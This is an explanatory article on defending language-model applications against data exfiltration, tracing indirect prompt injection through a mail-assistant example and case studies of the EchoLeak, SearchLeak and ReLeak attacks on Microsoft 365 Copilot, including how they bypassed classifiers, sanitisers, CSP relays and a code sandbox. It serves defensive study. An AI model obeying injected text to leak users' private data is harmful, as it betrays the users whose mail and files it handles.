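# Layered defences against data theft through the outputs of language-model applications

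## How a language model's answer can send data to an outsider

Exfiltration is the unauthorised transfer of private data to an outsider. Applications built on large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot, can allow this without anyone breaking into a computer. An outsider places text where the application will read it, such as in an email. The model treats part of that text as an instruction and writes private data into its answer in a form that other software acts on, such as the address of a picture. A web browser then requests the picture from the outsider's server and sends the private data in the request.

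Developers have built many controls against this kind of data theft, from filters that screen incoming text to rules about which servers an application may contact. What each control can stop depends on how the data gets out.

### One request through a mail assistant

Suppose an assistant reads a user's mail and files and answers in a web page. One message in the mailbox contains a six-digit login code, 482913, of the kind banks send to confirm a login. An outsider who already has the user's password needs only this code, but must get it within minutes. The scenario is realistic. *Microsoft Copilot* (2024), a post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, documents an email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot search a mailbox for Slack login codes. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a later attack on the same product, in which a six-digit security code appeared in the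 log of the attacker's server.

The user asks for a summary of the morning's mail. Ordinary code in the application searches the mailbox and collects the messages that look relevant, a step called retrieval. The application then combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the retrieved messages into a single text, called the prompt, and passes it to the model. The model extends the prompt one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

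The model returns text, some of which other software processes further. Models commonly write answers in Markdown, which uses punctuation marks to turn phrases into headings, links or pictures. The page's code translates the Markdown into HTML, and the browser displays the result. The model can also write a tool request, which is a request in a fixed format for the application to search the mailbox again, fetch a web page or run some code. The application does so and adds the result to the prompt, and the model continues from there. This loop can repeat many times for a single question from the user.

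The model itself never opens a network connection. Data reaches an outsider only when a browser, server or other program acts on what the model wrote, so a developer can place controls at several points after the model has produced unsafe output.

### Why the model follows a stranger's text

Suppose one of the morning's messages comes from an outsider and contains a passage meant for the assistant. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for planting instructions in content that a model reads and then follows. The attacker never uses the application. An attacker can send the instructions by email, whereas a hostile web page reaches the model only if someone's search retrieves it. Greshake and colleagues named assistants that read and send mail as likely targets. The user may see nothing odd. Microsoft (2025),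 describing its own defences, mentions that instructions can be hidden in white text on a white background or in non-printing characters, and adds that a plain text file can carry an injection just as well.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers solved SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data to the database separately so that it cannot interpret the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no place for such a fix. A model predicts the next token from all the text so far, and nothing in that operation separates instructions from data. The post calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that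 someone without its privileges can induce to misuse them.

Developers label the parts of a prompt with special markers around the user's words, the output of tools and so on. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether those labels determine how the model represents the text internally. They trained a classifier on the model's internal activations to recognise which label surrounded a piece of text, using identical web text under every label so that the classifier could learn only from the labels. They then relabelled an entire conversation, including the model's own reasoning, as the user's words. The style of the text outweighed the new label. On average, the classifier still gave the reasoning passages an 85% probability of being reasoning and a 2% probability of coming from the user.

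The same paper describes an experiment similar to the mail assistant case. An agent (a model that works through a task by calling tools) had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden request to upload a file of secrets from the agent's disk. The models tested were OpenAI's, up to GPT-5. A plain injected request succeeded in 0 to 2% of attempts on every model but one, where it succeeded in 26%. When Ye and colleagues added text that imitated the model's own reasoning, the success rate rose to between 56% and 70%. In a further set of 1,000 exfiltration attempts, the attacks that the classifier scored as least confusing succeeded 2% of the time, and those it scored as most confusing succeeded 70% of the time. The low rates for plain requests are real progress, but they were measured on familiar wording, and attackers can choose different wording.

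A different model design might make injections less likely to succeed. A conventional model turns each token into the same list of numbers whether the token belongs to an instruction or to a quoted email. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) applies a fixed rotation to the numbers for data tokens, so the model can distinguish them from instructions from its first layer onward. The application must know in advance which text is data, as a mail program does. Across open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45% to 36% on another. These reductions are useful, but many attacks still work. Microsoft designs its own products on the assumption that some injections will succeed.

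### How a web address carries the code

In the mail assistant, then, the injected passage has worked. The model has found the login code and writes an image into its summary.

The host name in a web address determines which server receives the request. A path follows the host name and normally identifies an item on that server. Some addresses also have parameters, which are named values after a question mark. The server's owner decides what the path and parameters mean, if anything. If the outsider owns the host, the model can write 482913 as a folder name in the path, even if no such folder exists, or as the value of a parameter. The server records the address of each request, and the outsider reads the number in the log. Encrypting the connection does not prevent this, because the outsider's server is the intended recipient.

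In the last step, the browser requests the image as soon as it appears in the page. A request that software makes without a click is called an auto-fetch. Rehberger demonstrated the whole sequence on Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023. In the attack described in Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, text on a web page led the chatbot to summarise the page and the conversation, encode the summary and append it to an image address. The image appeared only after two more turns of conversation, when a user would have had little reason to connect it with the page. An attacker could have placed the text in an advertisement or a reader's comment.

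### The routes out

Images are one of several channels. These channels differ in which program makes the request and what the victim has to do. An attack is zero-click if it needs nothing from the victim beyond normal use of the application, and one-click if the victim must click a link.

| Channel | What makes the request | What the victim must do |
|---|---|---|
| Link in the answer | The victim's browser | Click the link (one-click) |
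| Image in the answer | The victim's browser | Nothing beyond viewing the answer (zero-click) |
| Link preview | The messaging app or its servers | Nothing once the answer arrives (zero-click) |
| Fetch or search tool | The application's servers | Nothing after making an ordinary request (zero-click) |
| Generated file or message | The program that opens it | Open it, which is usually normal use (zero-click) |
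| Code sandbox | The isolated machine that runs the model's code | Nothing once the injected text is in the conversation (zero-click) |

Requiring a click, as in the first row, protects the user less than it seems to. Rehberger used links in the Copilot attack because Microsoft had already blocked the image route. He wrote the stolen text in Unicode characters that the screen does not show, so the user saw a harmless-looking link.

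Link previews can leak data without anyone clicking the link. Chat services such as Slack and Telegram fetch a linked page to show its title and a thumbnail, and PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* points out that a preview makes the same kind of request as a click. Slack previews links by default, according to Embrace The Red's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, but a developer can turn previews off with two settings in each message the application posts. The mail assistant would become open to this kind of leak if its developer let it answer in Slack as well as on its own page.

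Data can also leave through fetch tools and code sandboxes, without passing through the displayed answer. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which browses the web for a user. When the agent was connected to Gmail, one crafted email was enough to make it send inbox data to an attacker. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so controls on the victim's computer could not detect it. Code sandboxes are supposed to have no such path out, but Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reported one from ChatGPT's isolated code environment to the public internet, through which messages and uploaded files could leave. A search tool is usually less useful to an attacker because the query goes to the search company first.

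The image problem also arises in messages that a model generates. In May 2026 the software developer Simon Willison added a case involving Microsoft's Copilot Cowork to his running collection, *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*. The agent could email its own user without approval, and the images in that email loaded when the user opened it.

Tools that write to public places, such as a code repository, can send data to an outsider without using a web address. Microsoft also describes a covert channel in which the outsider can observe only whether a tool call took place, which conveys one bit. A six-digit code has a million possible values, or slightly less than 20 bits, so twenty such observations would be enough to reveal it.

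### Three conditions for a theft

All these attacks fail unless the application meets all three conditions that Willison (2025) listed in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*: it has access to private data, it takes in untrusted content, and it can communicate outward. The mail assistant meets all three, and an email account alone supplies the first two.

A layer is one control that can stop an attack even if the others have failed, and most layers address one of Willison's conditions. Permissions limit which private data the application can use. Microsoft, for example, lets an organisation label sensitive files and keep Copilot from summarising them. The developer of the mail assistant could likewise exclude login-code messages from retrieval, but then the assistant could not find them when the user asks.

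Untrusted content is harder to give up, because a mail assistant that can't read mail from strangers is of little use. Defences at this point therefore leave the content in and try to weaken its influence. They use detectors that look for injected instructions and training that makes the model less likely to follow them.

The largest group of layers acts on outward communication. A sanitiser removes or disables dangerous elements in the model's output before the page displays it. A Content Security Policy (CSP) gives the browser rules about which servers the page may load resources from. Egress control, enforced outside the model, limits the connections that servers and sandboxes may open. A URL provenance check decides whether a tool may fetch a web address based on where that exact address came from. Data labels apply to all three conditions. They record how secret a piece of data is and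 whether its source is trusted, so that the application can refuse an outward request once a prompt has contained both secret data and untrusted text.

Willison regards the outward channel as generally the easiest condition to remove, and companies have mostly acted on that view. Rehberger reported the image flaw in Bing Chat to Microsoft on 8 April 2023. Within the week, Roman Samoilenko reported the same flaw in ChatGPT, as Willison (2023) noted in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*. Microsoft told Rehberger on 15 June that it had a fix in place, which appeared to be at least partly a CSP that allowed images from only a few Microsoft domains. *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*, from Embrace The Red, records that Anthropic took two weeks in July to change Claude so that images loaded only after a click, which left the attack possible but no longer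 automatic. OpenAI at first declined to fix ChatGPT and began to do so only in December 2023. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) reports that OpenAI's mobile apps stayed vulnerable even then, and that its macOS app was released in 2024 without the protection. The paper lists eleven products with the image flaw, including Google Bard, Discord and GitHub Copilot Chat. In January 2026 Willison added another example, the mail program Superhuman, whose assistant could leak the contents of dozens of messages through an image when the user asked for a summary of recent mail.

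### Defence in depth

Each of those repairs closed one channel in one product. Defence in depth means using several layers, so that an attack that passes one still has to pass the next. Microsoft groups its layers into those that prevent injection, those that detect it and those that limit the damage. It also distinguishes probabilistic layers from deterministic ones, which matters more for a six-digit code. A probabilistic layer, such as a trained detector, makes an attack less likely to succeed. A deterministic layer guarantees that a particular attack fails whatever the model writes, provided the rule covers the case and the code enforces it correctly. In the mail assistant, if a detector missed the hostile email, the sanitiser might still delete the image, and if the sanitiser failed on some unusual notation, the CSP might still stop the browser from contacting the outsider. Several layers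 can also fail in turn, as *EchoLeak* (2025) documents in an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot.

Removing links from answers is the obvious choice for a developer who has time to add only one defence. Amazon chose it for its business assistant, Amazon Q, after a report of this kind of leak. In the mail assistant, it would block the leak in the first row of the table. It would also block the second if the same code removed images, and the third if the code ran before the answer reached the messaging service. It would not stop leaks through a fetch tool, a sandbox or a file with an image inside, because those requests don't pass through the displayed answer. Removing links is therefore not enough for an assistant with tools. For an assistant that only displays text, the protection depends on whether the code catches every form a link or an image can take, and on what other defences are in place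 when it misses one.

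## Three attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot that passed several controls

Microsoft 365 Copilot resembles the mail assistant. It reads an employee's email, chats and files, and answers questions about them in a web page or inside programs such as Outlook and Teams. Microsoft protects it with an injection detector, a sanitiser and a CSP, among other layers. Between June 2025 and December 2026, researchers at security companies published three sets of attacks, EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak, that got past several of these layers in a row. Microsoft had patched every flaw before the researchers described it publicly.

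Each flaw has a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Most also have a CVSS score, a severity rating from 0 to 10 that depends partly on how much data the flaw exposes and whether the attack requires the victim to do anything.

### EchoLeak

Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, built a working version of the EchoLeak attack in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. The attacker is an outsider who cannot log in to the victim's organisation or question its Copilot, but can email an employee. The attack begins when the employee asks Copilot something that leads it to retrieve that email. The paper *EchoLeak*, a case study by two researchers at George Washington University, traces the attack using Aim's account and names the control that failed at each step.

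The email first had to pass a trained classifier meant to block injected instructions, which Microsoft calls cross-prompt injection attempts. The classifier would have flagged a blunt order to Copilot to ignore its earlier instructions, but Aim's email read like a business request to the human recipient. A message asking a colleague to gather project files is normal office mail and becomes an attack only because a model acts on it, so a classifier that judges wording has little to detect. The email also gave a compliance reason for not mentioning it in the answer, so Copilot did not name it as a source, and the victim would have noticed at most a broken image.

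The next control was the sanitiser, which removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers. It recognised only the usual Markdown notation, in which the address directly follows the link's text. Markdown can produce the same link in a reference style, which puts a short label after the text and the address beside that label on a separate line. A reference-style link with confidential data in its address therefore reached the user. At this stage, the user still had to click the link for the data to be stolen.

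Using an image removed the need for a click, because the browser tried to load it as soon as the answer appeared. Markdown images also have a reference style, and the sanitiser missed that too. However, Copilot's CSP allowed images only from listed domains, and the attacker's domain was not listed, so the browser blocked the request.

Aim got around the CSP by using a service on the list of permitted domains. Microsoft Teams has a preview service that fetches any web address it receives as a parameter. Aim's image address pointed to this service, with the attacker's address, containing the stolen text, as the parameter. The browser sent the request because the Teams domain was on the list, and the Teams service then contacted the attacker's server. A permitted service that fetches other addresses on request is called a relay. The browser enforced the CSP correctly, but a CSP doesn't restrict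 which servers a permitted server can contact. Aim had also explored a fetching feature in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, before settling on Teams.

In the mail assistant, the code 482913 would leave the same way, inside a request to a server the developer had chosen to trust.

Microsoft had begun repairs by April 2025 and deployed a fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Its advisory (CVE-2025-32711) and Aim Security's account both appeared on 11 June. Aim gave the severity score as 9.3 in an email to SC Media (*Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*). The academic paper calls EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked on a product in commercial use. Microsoft said that no attacker had used the flaw.

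*EchoLeak* mentions two changes that Microsoft made to Copilot. One strips reference-style links and embedded images from content that comes from outside the organisation. The other reportedly lets organisations restrict Copilot's use of outside communications in certain contexts. Stripping links from incoming mail makes an attack harder to write, but a model can still compose a link that no email contained. Keeping outside mail away from Copilot protects better, but its answers then miss whatever customers and suppliers have written.

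### SearchLeak

The security company Varonis published SearchLeak on 15 June 2026, a year after EchoLeak. SearchLeak needs one click but no email already in the mailbox.

Copilot's search page for businesses accepts a query as a parameter in its URL. Copilot treated that parameter as instructions and acted on them as soon as the page opened. An attacker could therefore write instructions into a link and send it through any mail or chat service. Phishing filters should have been the first obstacle, but they check where a link leads, and this one led to a genuine Microsoft page.

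The next control should have been the guardrails inside Copilot, but the attacker's text arrived where Copilot expects the user's own request. A detector that looks for instructions in retrieved documents doesn't help there, because a user's request is supposed to be an instruction. The page also submitted the text without waiting for the user to press a key, so the victim had no chance to read it first. The Next Web notes that Varonis had earlier used the same one-click technique against the consumer version of Copilot in an attack called Reprompt, which Microsoft learned of in August 2025 and patched in January 2026. The researchers were surprised that it also worked on the business version, where they expected stricter protection.

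The injected instructions told Copilot to find an email and write its title into the address of an image. This time the image was in raw HTML. Microsoft's sanitiser for HTML wrapped Copilot's output in a code block, which makes a browser display HTML as text instead of rendering it.

The sanitiser ran too late. Copilot streams its answers, so the page shows the text while the model is still writing, but the sanitiser wrapped the answer in a code block only after the model had finished. Until then the browser received raw HTML, and it requested the image as soon as it appeared, so the data had already left before the code block was in place. This is a race condition, meaning that the result depends on which of two processes acts first. EchoLeak's sanitiser had failed because it did not recognise one notation, but even a sanitiser that recognised every notation would not have stopped this attack.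 Varonis therefore advises developers to clean the output as the page renders it.

Copilot's CSP still blocked the browser from loading images directly from the attacker's server, but it allowed images from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing's image search accepts a picture's web address, and Bing's servers fetch the picture to analyse it. The image address in Copilot's answer therefore pointed to Bing and contained the attacker's address. The browser sent a request to Bing, and Bing's servers then sent a second request to the attacker's server, which no rule in the victim's browser could block. This kind of flaw is called server-side request forgery, and Varonis points out that it is more than a decade old.

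Some services put a login code in an email's subject line, so the title alone would be enough for the outsider who wants 482913. The same method could reach anything the victim could open through Copilot, including meeting notes and SharePoint files.

Varonis argues that the attack needed all three weaknesses. The link let the attacker put HTML into the answer, the delay in the sanitiser let that HTML take effect, and Bing let the request get past the CSP. This supports the case for layers, but it also means that Microsoft could stop SearchLeak by fixing only one weakness, leaving the others for the next attacker to use. Varonis reports that Microsoft patched the chain but doesn't say which parts changed.

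Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) reproduces the public record, which shows that Microsoft reserved the number on 30 April 2026 and published the entry on 4 June, with an official fix already available. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, its highest category, but the score in the entry is only 6.5. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) lists the same flaw at 7.5. Both scores assume the same damage, and the one-point difference comes from whether the victim has to act. The lower score fits an attack that begins with a click, and The Next Web found it in both Microsoft's own record and the US National Vulnerability Database.

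Varonis then disclosed CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301) in August 2026. The attack again used malicious links and also tampered with what Copilot remembers between conversations. Cybersecurity Advisors Network's *Week 35* (2026) gives it a score of 8.8, and TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports a patch on Microsoft's servers.

### ReLeak

Cato Networks, a network security company, bought Aim Security in September 2025, and the team behind EchoLeak became Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026, the team published three more attack chains against Copilot, which *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presented as a sequel to EchoLeak, one year on.

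All three chains begin as EchoLeak did. An email with hidden instructions sits unread in the inbox until the employee asks Copilot an ordinary work question, and Copilot retrieves the email and follows the instructions. The employee does not have to open the message, click a link or approve a permission. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft's protections against cross-prompt injection blocked none of the chains. Microsoft had changed its defences since EchoLeak, but Copilot could still treat instructions in an outsider's email as part of its task. The chains differ in how the data leaves.

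**Images through Bing (CVE-2026-124115).** Copilot wrote confidential information into an image address in its answer. The browser loaded the image automatically, and Bing's servers forwarded the request to the attacker. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026) notes the similarity to SearchLeak, which needed at least one click. Cato reported its three findings to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August 2026, no more than eleven weeks after Microsoft published its SearchLeak entry with an official fix. Either that fix left Bing usable as a relay, or the researchers found another way to use Bing as one. Microsoft closed the new route on 15 November.

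**Generated files (CVE-2026-124132).** Copilot can create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files and save them in OneDrive or SharePoint. The injected instructions made it save a file containing a link with confidential data in the address. When Microsoft's servers processed the stored file in the background, they sent the data out. In Cato's tests this happened one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even when nobody opened the file.

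The sanitiser and the CSP did not apply here, because both protect the page on which the answer appears. A suspicious user could have closed the page and still lost the data. The delay matters for a login code, because an outsider who received 482913 after one minute could probably still use it, but many services would reject it after eight minutes. Other confidential data keeps its value much longer. Microsoft fixed this flaw on 11 November.

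**The code sandbox (CVE-2026-78501).** Copilot can also write Python programs and run them in a sandbox on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft guarantees in its documentation that such sandboxes have no incoming or outgoing network traffic, but Cato's researchers got around the network restrictions. Their code sent confidential data straight to an outside server, without needing a browser or a relay. Check Point Research had reported a similar flaw in ChatGPT's code environment earlier in the year.

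Network isolation is meant to be a deterministic layer. Here the rule covered the case, but Microsoft failed to enforce it. A developer who relied on the documentation had no reason to add another control behind the sandbox. Antipov adds that agents built with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can use the same code interpreter, though nobody has confirmed that the flaw extended to them.

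Microsoft patched the sandbox flaw first, on 17 September, four to seven weeks after the report. It rated the flaw critical and raised its severity score from 7.4 to 8.6. The Bing and file flaws took roughly twelve to sixteen weeks to fix. When Cato published its findings, neither had a confirmed public score, and their entries in the CVE catalogue were still only reserved.

Cato's researchers directed AI agents that wrote test scenarios, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. Adaptive attacks, which are revised after each failure, used to take a skilled person a lot of time. If agents can do much of the revising, a classifier that blocks the first few wordings helps the defender less than it once did.

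### What Microsoft repaired and what came back

Microsoft repaired each of these flaws, and the published versions of the attacks no longer work. Two weaknesses nevertheless outlived the individual repairs.

All three attacks used a Microsoft service as a relay. EchoLeak used Teams, while SearchLeak and ReLeak used Bing. A company of Microsoft's size runs many services that fetch web addresses for legitimate purposes, such as previews and image search. An allow-list that names a whole domain permits every such service on it, including any that another team adds later. Closing one relay leaves the others open, so Varonis recommends reviewing every listed domain for services that fetch user-supplied addresses.

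The other is the injection that Copilot obeys. According to Cato, Copilot could not reliably tell untrusted content from legitimate instructions, as David C had argued of language models in general. The researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. That criticism is fair for injection screening, since the same team succeeded with injection again eighteen months later. It is less fair for Copilot's defences as a whole. Two of ReLeak's three routes for taking data out depended on Copilot's ability to create files and run code, so the number of gaps partly reflects how much the product can now do. A working attack also shows only that a gap exists, not how many other attempts the classifier stops.

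The relays and the sandbox are the more serious failures by Microsoft's own reasoning, because the company expects some injections to succeed and relies on other layers to limit the damage. In these attacks, those layers let the data out. Microsoft has treated each case as a flaw to repair on its own servers, and its advisories for EchoLeak and ReLeak told customers they did not need to do anything.

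There is no evidence that criminals used any of these attacks. Microsoft said this about EchoLeak, the STAR Labs listing marks SearchLeak as not exploited, and Cato knew of no affected customers when it published ReLeak. This is only partly reassuring, because a victim would have had trouble noticing an attack. In the relay attacks, the organisation's network would have recorded only a request to a Microsoft service. In ReLeak's file and sandbox chains, the data left from Microsoft's servers without crossing that network. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026), published on a digital forensics site, suggests that investigators compare outside emails, Copilot answers that contain image addresses, and the browser's requests. For relay attacks, they would have to read the whole address of each request, since the host name would not look suspicious. Microsoft runs the relays, so it is much better placed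 than its customers to search for past abuse.

Aim Security, Varonis and Cato Networks, which found the flaws, all sell security products, and Cato's include tools for protecting and testing AI agents. That is a reason to discount their broader warnings, such as Varonis' prediction that flaws like SearchLeak will become "the backbone of enterprise attacks". The technical findings are better supported, because Microsoft issued fixes for all of the flaws. However, Cato is the only source for the details of ReLeak's Bing and file chains until the full CVE entries appear.

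The table sets each attack against the controls that stood in its way.

| Attack | Screening for injections | Cleaning of the displayed answer | Limits on outside connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | The classifier missed instructions worded as office mail | The sanitiser missed reference-style Markdown | The CSP permitted a Teams relay |
| SearchLeak | The instructions came in a link to a genuine Microsoft page, in place of the user's request | The sanitiser ran after the browser had requested the image | The CSP permitted a Bing relay |
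| ReLeak, images | Microsoft's protections did not block the email | The image still loaded | Bing again acted as a relay |
| ReLeak, generated files | Microsoft's protections did not block the email | Not in the path: the data left in a saved file | The CSP did not apply to Microsoft's servers, which made the request |
| ReLeak, code sandbox | Microsoft's protections did not block the email | Not in the path: the data left from running code | The researchers got around the sandbox's network block |

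## Cleaning the model's output before it is displayed

Microsoft's sanitiser missed one notation in EchoLeak and ran too late in SearchLeak. A developer can avoid both faults by parsing the model's answer with the same parser the display uses, keeping only elements on a short list of harmless ones, and finishing before any of the answer enters the page. The sanitiser still protects only the page it was built for.

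### How a sanitiser works

A parser is a program that works out the structure of a text from the rules of its format. For Markdown, it produces a syntax tree, in which the answer contains paragraphs, the paragraphs contain text and links, and each link has an address. A sanitiser for the mail assistant could work in six steps:

1. Convert the text to one standard Unicode form and delete characters that the screen does not show, such as those that hid stolen text in Rehberger's Copilot attack.
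2. Parse the text with the same library and settings as the display. Markdown parsers differ in detail, and text that looks plain to one can become a link in another.
3. Walk the syntax tree and visit every element, including those inside tables, quotations and link text.
4. Keep an element only if its type is on an allow-list, such as paragraphs, headings, lists, emphasis and code. If the list includes links, check each address too.
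5. Build new HTML from the elements that remain, instead of cutting pieces out of the original text.
6. Escape everything else, which means replacing characters such as the less-than sign with codes that make the browser display them. Any HTML tags the model wrote then appear as ordinary text.

Deleting every invisible character during normalisation would damage legitimate text, because Persian and several Indian scripts use these characters to control how letters join, and many emoji contain them.

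No later code should alter the cleaned output. Cure53's *DOMPurify*, the documentation for a widely used HTML sanitiser, warns that changing HTML after cleaning it can easily undo the protection. In the mail assistant, this could happen if a convenience feature turned bare web addresses into links after the sanitiser had finished.

### What a pattern search misses

A quicker method is to search the answer for anything that looks like a link and delete it. The usual search pattern matches an opening square bracket, everything up to the first closing bracket, and an opening parenthesis right after it. The table shows five ways the assistant could write a link to a map, with ADDRESS in place of a real web address. The last column gives the element type that remark, a common Markdown parser, reports.

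| Form | What the model writes | Pattern finds it? | What the parser reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inline link | `[map](ADDRESS)` | Yes | Link |
| Inline link with inner brackets | `[map [north]](ADDRESS)` | No | Link |
| Reference link | `[map][m]` and, on another line, `[m]: ADDRESS` | No | Link reference, plus a definition with the address |
| Raw HTML | `<a href="ADDRESS">map</a>` | No | HTML |
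| Automatic link | `ADDRESS` | No | Link, if the developer has turned on automatic links |

Developers could write more patterns, but they would have to anticipate every form the display accepts. Some of those forms come from settings chosen for convenience. For example, LangChain, which makes widely used software for building language-model applications, recommends GitHub's version of Markdown for chat displays, partly because it turns bare web addresses into links.

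A parser finds all five forms, but the code that walks the syntax tree must still handle each type. ainoya.dev's *Rendering Markdown Images in LLM Apps* rightly advises developers to edit the tree because escape characters and unusual input can defeat a pattern. But its sample code removes only elements of type "image". Remark gives reference-style images a different type, so the code would leave them in place, as Microsoft's sanitiser did in EchoLeak. The code also deletes elements from a list while stepping through it, which makes it skip the element after each deletion, so if two images are directly adjacent, the second is not removed.

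The post's other sample allows images from trusted hosts by checking whether the image's address begins with a trusted one. An attacker can pass this check by registering a domain and creating a host name under it that starts with the trusted name. Code should instead extract the host name with a URL parser and compare the whole name. An allow-list of element types would have prevented the mistake with reference images, because any type the developer forgot would be removed from the answer.

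### Sanitisers for scripts let images through

Most ready-made sanitisers address cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an outsider gets a script to run in someone else's web page. In an example from DOMPurify's documentation, cleaning an image with a script attached removes the script but keeps the image and its address. This is enough to prevent XSS, but it does nothing against exfiltration.

GitLab Duo, an assistant on a site where programmers store and review code, cleaned its answers with DOMPurify, which keeps images, forms and links by default. Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft* describes how instructions hidden in a public project made Duo copy a victim's private code into an image address. Legit Security reported the problem in February 2025, and GitLab stopped Duo from displaying images and forms that point outside GitLab's own domain.

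*EchoLeak* recommends reducing answers to a "safe subset" of HTML and Markdown, but that subset still includes links and plain images. The paper's table of expected effects therefore lists a Markdown allow-list as failing against an image that loads automatically, and the CSP as the defence meant to stop it.

The best-known industry guidance has moved towards covering this case. OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes lists of common software risks, defines improper output handling as passing a model's output to other software without enough checking or cleaning. Its entry on this risk, *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, recommends treating the model like any other user and encoding its output for the place where it will be used. It also recommends a strict CSP, though as a defence against XSS. Most of its examples involve output that runs as code, but in one, a web page summariser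 sends private data to an attacker's server. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) connects the entry to older software weaknesses, including the failure to escape output properly.

OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its top-ten list in August. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the entry on output handling now explicitly covers displays that automatically fetch resources named in the model's output. The entry also fell from fifth place to tenth, the largest drop on the list. Invicti, which sells security testing software, attributes the fall to other risks being more urgent. The fall is a poor reason to give output cleaning less attention, because a community vote determines three-quarters of each ranking and recorded incidents determine the rest. On incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten.

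### Cleaning an answer while it streams

Streaming makes it harder to time the cleaning. The answer arrives in chunks, and a link or an HTML tag can begin in one chunk and end in another. Cleaning each chunk separately would therefore miss a link or tag split this way.

Chrome for Developers' *Best practices to render streamed LLM responses* (2025) recommends checking all the text received so far whenever a chunk arrives, and stopping the display if the sanitiser removes anything. But the accompanying code runs DOMPurify on the Markdown before another program converts it to HTML. A Markdown image is still plain text at that point, so DOMPurify has nothing to remove, and the conversion then creates the image. The code also decides whether to stop from DOMPurify's record of removed items, which Cure53 tells developers not to use for security decisions.

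Nalpas (2026), in later guidance on the same site, puts the steps in a better order. A parser builds the HTML elements in an off-screen buffer, a sanitiser cleans them, and the clean copy goes into the page. Two problems remain for a mail assistant. The sample's allow-list permits images and links with any web address. A browser also normally starts loading an image as soon as code gives the image element an address, even if the element never enters the page. The off-screen buffer prevents flicker but may not stop this request. It is safer to clean the syntax tree, which is only data, before creating any browser elements.

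A sanitiser also needs each element to be complete before checking it. Shopify describes a buffer that it built for Sidekick, its assistant for shop owners. When the model writes an opening bracket, the code holds back the characters that follow, because they might form a link. It releases the whole link when the closing parenthesis arrives, or releases everything as plain text if a character arrives that can't belong to a link. Shopify built the buffer to stop half-written Markdown from flashing on the screen, but it also lets a sanitiser check the full address before the link appears.

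Shopify's sample code handles only inline links. The company suggests using a parser generator to cover more of Markdown, since writing all its rules by hand would be a huge job. For security, the application must display reference links and HTML tags as plain text until the code can handle them.

Buffering a single link causes only a short pause. SvelteMarkdown, a component for displaying streamed answers, gives 30 to 80 tokens per second as a typical speed. At that speed, a 24-token link would appear 0.3 to 0.8 seconds late. Holding back an entire 400-token answer would take 5 to 13 seconds, so developers prefer to buffer individual elements. The buffer also needs a maximum length, or one unclosed bracket could hold up the rest of the answer.

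Reference links are harder to handle because the address may come at the end of the answer. The assistant can show the link's text as plain text until the address arrives, then run the check. Later text can also change the meaning of other earlier text. TanStack, which makes another Markdown renderer, advises developers to turn off a feature that lets a closing marker reclassify the start of an answer as metadata. An application that parses the answer again after each chunk should clean the whole new tree each time.

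Browsers may eventually take over some of this work. Chrome for Developers' *Declarative partial updates* (2026) describes new functions that insert HTML into a page as it streams and pass it through a sanitiser by default. In September 2026 these functions were still behind an experimental setting, with release planned for Chrome 155. Firefox and Safari did not support them. Developers would still have to decide which links and images the sanitiser permits.

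### What to do with links and images

There are four main choices, and an application can make a different one for links than for images.

| Choice | How data could still leave | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the element | Not through this element | The link or picture, and perhaps the source of a claim |
| Show it as plain text | The user copies the address into a browser, or another program turns it back into a link | The convenience of clicking, and some readability if the address is long |
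| Show the full destination and wait for a click | The user clicks | Time spent reading addresses, and pictures that load immediately |
| Keep only permitted hosts | A permitted host passes the data on | Links and pictures from everywhere else |

Removing images barely affects the mail assistant's user, because a summary of the morning's mail rarely needs a picture from an outside server. cloudstreet-dev's *Output Exfiltration*, a chapter of an online book, describes this as the defence that takes the least effort, but notes that consumer products often can't do without images. It recommends an allow-list of hosts for most products. Willison's *GitHub Copilot Chat* records that GitHub made a similar choice in 2024, when it blocked Markdown images from untrusted domains in its programming assistant. EchoLeak's reference-style images disprove the chapter's claim that stripping image Markdown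 with a basic search tool catches the entire class of attack.

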